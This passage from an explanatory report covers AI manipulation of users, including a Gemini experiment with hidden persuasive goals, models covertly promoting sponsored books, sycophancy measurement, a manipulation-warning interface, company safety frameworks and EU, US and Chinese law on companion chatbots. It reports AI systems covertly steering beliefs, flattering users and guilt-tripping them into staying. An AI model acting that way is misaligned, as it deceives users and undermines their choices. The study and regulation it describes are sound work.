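The sceptics are probably right that more false or worthless material won't automatically lead to more false beliefs. Ferrara is probably right that people will have to check more and that dishonest people will exploit the doubt. His prediction that societies might stop relying on digital evidence has much less support. Schiff and colleagues found no general fall in trust in the media, even among people who had just read a politician's false claim of fakery, though repeated claims over several years might have a different effect.

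Ferrara makes testable predictions. He expects people to rely more on authenticated sources, corrections to take longer to reach those who saw a false claim, institutions to spend more on verification, and public figures to dismiss real evidence as fake more often during major events. Researchers could usefully start by counting false denials in each election since 2016. They would have to adjust for the growing number of recordings, which gives politicians more to deny.

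### When is distrust reasonable?

Losing trust isn't always bad. If 80% of clips are real, a viewer whose confidence in a typical clip falls from 99% to 80% has responded correctly to the evidence. A viewer who rejects every clip has overreacted and will be wrong about four in five.

The same applies to news. Suppose a reader believes 80% of true stories and 30% of false ones. After hearing a lot about AI fakes, she believes only 60% of true stories and 10% of false ones. She falls for fewer fakes, but if nine in ten of the stories she reads are true, the share she judges correctly drops from 79% to 63%. If half the stories were false, the share would be 75% both before and after. Whether general suspicion helps depends on how much of what people encounter is false, so the sceptics' evidence on exposure matters.

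With AI assistants, too much trust may be the bigger problem. In 2025, journalists found significant issues in almost half of the assistants' news answers, so it would have been reasonable to doubt them. The Reuters Institute found that people who knew more about AI's limitations tended to trust it slightly less. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) found that many people who saw AI search answers said they checked them against traditional sources when the subject was health or politics, which seems sensible with a fast but unreliable source.

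Even reasonable distrust can be unfair to the people who have to overcome it. A large broadcaster can prove where its footage came from, but a refugee who filmed an attack on a cheap phone may be unable to. Ferrara warns that people without lawyers, specialist tools or verified identities could suffer most. Viewers who doubt the refugee's video may be judging the odds correctly and still be dismissing a true account.

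### How could researchers isolate AI's contribution?

Randomly assigning people to different news feeds for several months would test AI's effect on trust better than comparing surveys from different years, which can't separate that effect from those of elections, wars and changes of government. Some feeds would contain extra AI-made images and articles that content rules allow, while others would contain similar material made by people. Adding items known to be AI-made would work better than trying to remove AI-made items, because no detector would find them all.

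Half of each group could also see news reports about deepfakes. If those reports reduced trust but the AI-made material did not, fear of fakes would be reducing trust more than the fakes were. Researchers would need to measure trust in individual items, institutions and AI products separately, and test whether participants could still tell true stories from false ones, since a fall in trust might be an improvement if participants were rejecting more false stories.

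Such an experiment would have to be large. If 45% of people trust the news and AI-made material reduces this by two percentage points, researchers would need about 9,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A poll of 1,000 people could easily miss it.

The liar's dividend would be easier to study. Researchers could repeat the experiments by Schiff and colleagues with current viewers and compare support for a politician who says "I never said that" with support for one who says AI made the video. Any additional support for the second would be the part of the dividend that depends on AI.

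Experiments on individuals would still miss changes that affect a whole society, such as newspapers publishing fewer eyewitness videos because checking them costs too much. Researchers could look for these changes by comparing countries where an AI product arrived at different times. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 70% of people in Argentina had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week, compared with 29% in France. If trust in news fell by six points in a country that had just received AI search answers and by four points in a similar country without them, the feature might account for two of the six points.

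That conclusion would hold only if trust would otherwise have changed equally in both countries. A change of government in one of them could easily make the comparison invalid, as the swings in trust among American Republicans and Democrats suggest. Researchers would therefore need data from several countries, including several years from before the feature launched.

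## How can developers test for manipulation and reduce it?

Before launching a product, a developer can measure how its model behaves toward users, though not a fall in public trust. Many tests do this without human participants. DarkBench, for example, used prewritten prompts, and other tests use a second model to play the user. Akbulut and colleagues argue that such tests can show what a model does but not whether it changes anyone's mind. Their experiments at Google DeepMind measured both.

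### Nine experiments in three countries

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, on people in the UK, the US and India. In each country they ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in pounds or rupees, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects.

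The researchers then randomly divided people into three groups. The first group talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The second group talked to a version that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers gave it no instructions to manipulate and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The third group read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

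Participants gave their opinions again after at least five exchanges with the model or after reading the cards. In the table, "Changed sides" is the share of people who began on the opposite side and ended up agreeing with the model or the cards. "Became surer" is the share of the remaining people who moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale.

| Subject and result | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a hidden goal | Cards |
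|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: became surer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: became surer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: became surer | 59% | 50% | 58% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more people's minds than the cards did. In health, the version not instructed to manipulate strengthened people's views less often than the cards did, a statistically significant difference.

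The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information it had received. Participants rated this version 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.3 for the equivalent version in the policy experiments, and found it very repetitive. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

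The quality of the cards affects how dangerous the model appears. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation worked best in finance and worst in health, but they judge this by the model's advantage over the cards. The model told to manipulate increased people's certainty more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Its advantage in finance was large partly because the finance cards were weak.

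Participants also made decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, about 40% of those who talked to either version of the model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. The model did not significantly increase donations to a campaign group or spending on a trial of the supplement, but it did persuade more people to stake a small bonus on their investment strategy (about 61%, compared with 52% in the card group).

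### Why a count of manipulative tactics can't certify a model

In the policy experiments, the researchers had another language model check every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, maligning other people, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds about policy.

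People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting it. The researchers also had to correct the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. Even so, a developer can't assume that halving the number of tactics would halve the effect.

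A model with a low count can therefore still be persuasive. The eight tactics don't include flattery or the selective use of true facts, so a chatbot could do both constantly and score zero. A high count is still a reason to change the model, because each manipulative attempt is a process harm whether or not it works.

Even a low rate per reply can affect many conversations. If 8.8% of replies contain a tactic and replies are independent of each other, 37% of five-reply conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The true share is probably lower, because a model that has used one tactic may be more likely to use another with the same person.

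The counts also depend on what the checking model labels as manipulative. On clear examples that experts had labelled, it was right 95% of the time. On a set chosen to include difficult cases, it matched human judgements only 57% of the time. People found these cases hard too. In a small sample, experts agreed only slightly with the checking model, and agreed with non-experts no more often than chance would predict.

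Replacing real people with simulated users can distort the results further. When another model played the participants, the share of replies containing a tactic rose to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate and 22.3% for the model with only a hidden goal, more than double the rates seen with real people. Simulations are still useful for finding problems because they are cheap and expose nobody to manipulation.

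The simulations also included a version of Gemini told only to help the user decide. Only 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, which suggests that the hidden goal caused much of the manipulation, even though the researchers hadn't told the model with that goal to manipulate. Real participants never talked to the version without the hidden goal, so the experiments don't show how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use. The experiments also didn't cover companionship, romance or mental health, where the evidence of harm from chatbots is most worrying.

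### Why results from one country may not transfer

Twenty-two of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US showed a significant difference, but only five of the 14 comparisons between the UK and the US did.

Indian participants were more likely to take actions that matched their final opinions in the policy and health experiments, but less likely to become surer of those opinions. Developers might therefore have reached opposite conclusions about how easily people in India are influenced, depending on whether they measured only opinions or only actions.

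But these comparisons combined everyone in each country, including those who had only read cards. They show that people responded differently to the experiments, not that AI manipulation itself worked better in one country. The topics also differed between countries. Indians discussed farm subsidies and a national minimum wage, while Americans discussed public broadcasting and work requirements for Medicaid, the government health programme for people on low incomes. The experiments can't establish which population is most vulnerable, but they are good evidence that developers should test a product in each country where they plan to sell it.

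### What the companies have promised

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation and kept it in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Under this version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably lead to severe harm on a large scale. Google would then have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public.

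Google calls this threshold exploratory and doesn't put a number on "substantially", so the finding that 49% of people changed sides on policy can't establish whether Gemini had crossed it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the framework, mainly criticises Google for still relying on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

The threshold also applies only to misuse, so it wouldn't cover a companion chatbot that makes its own users dependent. In April, Google added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm in some risk areas, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. Google says its other safety practices address risks outside the framework.

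OpenAI, by contrast, announced in April 2025 that it would deal with persuasion outside its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. It would instead use its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than persuasion.

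OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, does list harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. OpenAI has defined three levels of risk for each of the others but none for manipulation. It thinks it can often address manipulation better by monitoring products after release than by testing models beforehand.

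This approach makes sense for covert influence campaigns, because a test of the model can't reveal that one customer runs fifty fake accounts. OpenAI has caught such customers by investigating them. The approach makes less sense for flattery, which involves no suspicious customer to investigate. A sycophancy test before release might have stopped the GPT-4o update.

The document also gives examples of severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to each of a million people probably wouldn't qualify, however large the total harm.

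OpenAI's Model Spec addresses flattery more directly. OpenAI announced a version dated 29 October 2026, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

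In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that criticises any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, ChatGPT can point out that they may regret it later. But it shouldn't act on an assumption about what the user "really" wants, because this would override the user's judgement. The rule could discourage both flattery and well-meant manipulation, in which a chatbot steers people towards what is supposed to be good for them.

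Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI left its most basic commitments unchanged. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these included a promise not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which relies more on character and less on rules. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not flatter people, exploit their psychological weaknesses or try to maximise engagement. The constitution covers more of the harms that break no content rule than Google's threshold does, but it contains no measurement that would stop a release.

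### Do models behave as their developers intend?

A behaviour specification protects users only if the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against published specifications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on the then-current version of Claude's constitution. GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79%, but did worse on some important points, including avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have also departed from their specifications. In the book experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 followed an instruction to promote sponsored books covertly.

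One possible explanation is that training teaches good behaviour only in situations like those the developer trained on. A model might learn to criticise weak business plans but still tell users that their partners are entirely to blame for every argument. Anthropic found that Claude was more sycophantic in relationship guidance than in personal guidance overall, which is consistent with this explanation.

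A model's responses to a few dilemmas may not show how it will behave in ordinary use. Developers that rely on a model's character to prevent manipulation therefore need to test it in the situations where people will use it, including long conversations.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend working out how a product influences people before choosing a remedy. They distinguish mechanisms such as building trust, seeming human, personalising messages, exploiting biases and changing the options a user sees. A developer who knows which mechanism a product uses can try to weaken it without making the chatbot less useful in other ways. They also suggest using a language model to classify replies as manipulative and having testers try to provoke manipulation before release.

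Later experiments support this approach, because remedies that didn't address the mechanism of manipulation had little effect. A machine-like tone didn't weaken the influence of flattery. Removing a chatbot's sales pitch worked much better than adding "Sponsored" labels, which did little to counter it.

To reduce flattery, developers can change what they reward in training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. But scores from different companies don't show whose model flatters people less, because the companies measure flattery differently. OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 came from prepared prompts, while Anthropic's figure for Claude was a share of real conversations.

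A model's sycophancy score can also improve because the model disagrees more often with everyone, including users who are right. Suppose a test contains 100 messages from users who are wrong and 100 from users who are right. One model agrees with five of the users who are wrong and 95 of those who are right. Another agrees with two who are wrong and only 60 who are right. If the developer counts only mistaken agreement, the second model looks better, even though it contradicts 40 users who are right.

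A useful test would count both kinds of error. It would also give the model some information about the user, as a memory feature does, because that information can make sycophancy worse.

Some remedies change the product around the model but not the model itself. In August 2025 OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change how the chatbot responds when they come back. Because the reminders target long sessions, they would also do little about bad advice in short ones.

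OpenAI could measure the effect of reminders by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its users and asking both halves about their well-being several weeks later. If the reminders reduced use, the trial would also help to show whether heavy use of ChatGPT makes people lonelier, which the MIT study left open.

### Exposing manipulation during the conversation

Developers can also show users what a chatbot is doing while they can still resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested DISARM, an interface that warns people about emotionally manipulative tactics. It first interrupts the conversation to say that the chatbot may be manipulative, then adds tags below suspicious replies to identify the kind of pressure. Users can open a tag to see the suspicious words, the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary tracks the tactics across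 the conversation.

The researchers developed the design by watching 12 people use an early version. The participants liked the tags, and one said they had felt the chatbot pushing them but hadn't known how. The group rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation, which some found overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler summary. The early chatbot was also so obviously manipulative that participants saw little need for the warnings. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

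In that experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who had DISARM's warnings moved 78% less towards that objective than those who didn't. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

This result is much stronger than the book experiment's result for "Sponsored" labels. DISARM may have worked better because it points to particular words and explains how they work, whereas a label shows only that someone has paid. But the tasks were also very different, so the two results don't prove that explanations work better than labels.

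Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it doesn't show how well a detection tool would work in everyday use, when most replies would be honest. Suppose the tool catches 94% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If one reply in 100 is manipulative, 1,000 replies would produce about nine correct warnings and 20 false ones. Users might ignore the warnings or stop trusting good advice. Smith and colleagues recognise the danger of encouraging indiscriminate distrust.

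DISARM also looks for emotional manipulation, so it isn't designed to catch a chatbot that calmly presents only the facts that favour one side. A company that profits from manipulation has little reason to install such a tool. Someone else could offer it as a browser extension, but outsiders can't see a commercial chatbot's instructions and would have to guess at its hidden incentives from what it tells users.

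## Which laws restrict manipulation and require disclosure?

Developers' tests and design changes are mostly voluntary, but legislatures can require companies to act. The EU has a general ban on manipulative AI. American states have focused on companion chatbots, and China regulates services that imitate human emotion.

### The EU's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The European Commission explained the ban in guidelines published that month. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines aren't binding but are the best available indication of how authorities will read the law.

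An AI system on the EU market breaks Article 5(1)(a) if it meets three conditions:

- **Technique:** It uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion of behaviour:** The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
- **Significant harm:** That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

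The Commission interprets "purposefully" to include manipulation that nobody intended. It says a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone wanting it to, for example because they scored well in training on human feedback. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

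Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only when a system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but authorities don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both bans require actual or likely outcome harm, so a system that causes only a process harm violates neither.

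### Guilt and flattery under Article 5

Suppose a companion chatbot begs its user not to leave whenever they say goodnight. The user can see what it is doing, but the ban also covers influence that people notice and can't resist. It is harder to show that the begging distorts behaviour, because the Commission requires a substantial effect. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, begging kept people an average of 26 seconds longer than a polite goodbye, so begging at a single goodbye would almost certainly be legal.

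A user who has stayed up most nights for six months and stopped seeing friends has a much better case. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Another is a legal companion that uses human-like emotion to keep people engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Many real products probably fall between these two examples.

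Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't protect an adult just because they were lonely. The Commission says that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation. The article would protect a twelve-year-old because of their age, and the Commission's guidelines specifically warn about systems that simulate emotion and foster unhealthy attachment in children.

Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, an assistant calls the plan brilliant, and the restaurant fails. The Commission's examples of financial harm mostly involve fraud, hidden cues or targeting poor or elderly people. A regulator could still argue that the praise was deceptive, since the Commission counts misleading information as deceptive if it has the effect of deceiving people, even if no one intended it to.

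The provider would reply that the model made a mistake. The Commission is willing to excuse false statements that a system makes incidentally, particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards. The case might therefore depend on whether the provider tested for sycophancy and what it did about the results. A company that released a model after its own testers had found its behaviour slightly off, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would be in a weaker position than one that had tested for sycophancy and reduced it.

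The regulator would also need reason to think that the flattery changed the decision, because many people invest in friends' restaurants without a chatbot's encouragement. Losing one's life savings would surely be significant harm, but losing €200 probably wouldn't be. Article 5(1)(b) can cover users who are unemployed or heavily in debt, but the assistant would have to exploit that situation, and a model that praises everybody's plans doesn't obviously do so. Most flattery would probably fall outside both bans.

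### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also regulates the most capable general-purpose models, whoever uses them. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that arise from what the models can do. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

The Code requires its signatories to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories must decide what level of risk they will accept, test the model against it, add safeguards where necessary and report to the Commission's AI Office. These requirements probably explain why OpenAI's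 Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation although its Preparedness Framework doesn't.

The Code can cover some harms that fall outside Article 5. A voter who changes sides after hearing selected facts has suffered no physical, psychological or financial harm, but a model that could do this to millions of voters might pose a systemic risk. But the Code's word "strategic" is an awkward fit for flattery that serves no plan. The Code also lets developers set their own thresholds and doesn't apply to small models, such as the open-weight Llama model that researchers made roughly as persuasive as GPT-4o.

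The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities were originally responsible for enforcing Article 5, but Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* reports a deal to make the AI Office responsible for enforcement for general-purpose AI systems.

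### What companies must disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure whether or not anyone is harmed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed several other parts of the Act. But Article 50 still applied from 2 August, according to the law firm COBALT.

| Who must act | Duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot providers | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Not if it is obvious |
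| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark outputs so that software can detect them | Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
| Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it | Exceptions for dealing with crime |
| Organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered the material | Text is exempt if a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

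Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes a four-month extension for marking existing systems' output. The extension ended on 2 December, so all four duties now apply. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, confirms the exception for chatbots that are obviously artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

These duties fill some of the gaps in providers' usage policies. A politician who publishes recordings of their own cloned voice in languages they don't speak would probably have to label them, because the recordings could pass for real ones. An AI-written travel guide needs only a mark that software can read, because its list of good beaches isn't a matter of public interest.

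### Two EU proposals

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and apply 12 months after entering into force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions.

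Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whether or not they cause significant harm. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar ban in the existing Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

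The proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that unfair practices must not distort (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Making someone feel guilty to keep them talking to a companion chatbot could therefore be illegal even if they lose nothing but time. The proposal also covers vulnerability caused by personal circumstances, so it might protect a person in deep grief whom Article 5(1)(b) doesn't.

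It is less clear whether the law would cover flattery. A regulator would have to persuade a court that a model's compliments are part of how a company designs or operates its interface, which is an unusual way to describe a conversation.

The proposal also includes a blacklist of designs that would always count as unfair. An earlier draft listed ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The proposal would ban false claims that a product has almost sold out, for example, and let consumers turn off addictive features that encourage excessive spending, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves users with too much of the work.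 That worry is reasonable for companion chatbots, since the users who most need to turn off a feature may be the most attached to it.

The Commission had proposed the EU KIDS Act two months earlier, on 17 September. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, companion and general-purpose chatbots open to minors could not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They also could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Providers would have to assess these risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

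In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) welcomes the move from judging single outputs to judging the whole relationship, but doubts that providers can tell when attachment becomes dependency. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager every evening may be doing what it should. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training is one reason chatbots are so agreeable.

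### Companion chatbots in the United States

California and New York passed the first American laws on companion chatbots in 2025. The table describes them as enacted.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Chatbots that respond like people and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | AI designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters |
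| Disclosure | Say the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it human | Say it isn't human at the start and every three hours of continued use |
| Suicide and self-harm | Have a protocol for responding and referring users to crisis services | Have a protocol for detecting and referring users to crisis services |
| Extra duties to known minors | Suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual images | None |
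| Penalty | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, so it may include general-purpose products like ChatGPT, whereas New York's defines them by what they are designed for. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, stresses that Californians can sue without waiting for a regulator. However, before passing California's law, SB 243, legislators removed a requirement that companies prevent rewards and other features that encourage excessive use.

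California and New York both went further in 2026, mainly to protect children. On 10 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everybody the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The wider package of laws limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*) and penalises companies for harm to children (Associated Press, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). In late October New York banned certain "unsafe" chatbot behaviours towards children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026) describes these restrictions as farther-reaching.

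Mills lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws that now constrain companion services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures that year.

The tracker also covers bills in Congress. The best known is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. Every chatbot would have to tell users that it is AI at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that. Violations could cost up to $100,000.

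### China's rules

China regulates emotional AI for adults as well as children. Five government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China published interim measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. Jiang (2026) describes them as a response to the technology's growing risks in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*.

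China's rules bar providers from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). A chatbot that begs a child every night to stay might well be promoting a harmful habit, and a regulator wouldn't first have to prove that the child had suffered significant harm. Providers that break the rules are liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

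The measures' official aims include national security and the public interest as well as individual rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* classifies Article 12, which requires service agreements, as a user identification rule. People may be less willing to confide in a chatbot if the provider knows who they are and must also protect the state. An ordinary assistant that praises a bad investment would probably fall outside the measures because it doesn't offer a sustained emotional relationship.

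### What the laws miss

Article 5 is hard to apply to small harms spread across many people. If flattery costs a million people €50 each, the total loss is €50 million, but nobody has lost enough for the harm to be significant. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, which would probably exclude this example. Article 5 is even harder to apply to damage to public trust, because no particular person has made a harmful decision.

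Serious harm can also go unpunished because nobody can trace it to the product. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's 10 million users would make a ruinous financial decision this year anyway, and a more flattering model raises this to 1.1%. The new model would cause 10,000 of the 110,000 ruinous decisions, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 9%. An individual who complained would probably fail, even though the total damage would be very large.

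Article 5 gives regulators a way round this problem, because they need only a plausible link between the technique and harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission says authorities should consider scientific knowledge and information about a system's real effects. Regulators could rely on a company's own A/B tests instead of one user's story, but the tests help only if they measure the relevant harm, such as lost savings, and not just thumbs-up ratings and daily visits.

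Disclosure duties avoid the problem of proof because a regulator can check whether the notice appeared. But they don't stop a chatbot from flattering users. A user who knows that ChatGPT is a machine may still believe its praise, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked just as well when people thought it came from an AI. Reminders every three hours also miss people who talk to a companion chatbot for half an hour every night, even if they become dependent on it.

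### Enforcement so far

No regulator seems to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) of the EU AI Act. The actions against companion apps that Mills describes mostly rely on other laws. Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly because of inadequate age checks, rather than for making users dependent. Campaigners sent the US Federal Trade Commission a complaint, but a complaint only asks the regulator to act. Companies have also settled five wrongful-death cases, and people can sue under general consumer law.

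The lack of fines is only weak evidence that the AI Act's bans are useless. Companies may have changed their products to avoid breaking them, and the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models only four months ago. But until a regulator or court applies Article 5 to a real chatbot, nobody can say with much confidence how far the bans extend.

### Do vague bans discourage ordinary persuasion?

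A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover has good reason to avoid anything that might count as manipulation. It could stop its chatbot from encouraging people to quit smoking, writing a moving appeal for a charity or telling a grieving user that it is sorry. The company would not be fined for making its chatbot too bland, so most of the harm from its caution would fall on users.

Newsom made a similar argument in October 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said such broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. Washenko (2026) notes in *CA governor signs 'landmark' laws on youth use of social media* that the laws Newsom signed in September 2026 also have critics.

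To address this concern, the Commission says authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly because the fines are high. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, and advertising isn't manipulative merely because it uses AI to match people's preferences. The Commission also permits a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts.

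But its description of persuasion is strict. A persuasive system should be open about its objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate that information. The petition chatbots tested by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues would not meet this standard because they hid their purpose, and neither would much ordinary campaigning. The chatbots would probably still be legal, but only because signing a petition to protect trees does nobody significant harm.

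The harm threshold therefore protects ordinary persuasion better than the definition of manipulation does, but it allows most of the flattery and guilt-tripping that researchers have measured. Removing it, as the Digital Fairness Act would for businesses dealing with consumers, makes the vagueness of "manipulate" a more serious problem. A blacklist of specific practices reduces that problem, because a company can easily tell whether it has invented a shortage. The Commission could add new designs to the list without passing another law, so it could ban begging users to stay if the evidence supported it. Flattery is much harder to list, because the same compliment may be deserved in some cases.

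## Can courts hold AI companies liable for how their chatbots treat users?

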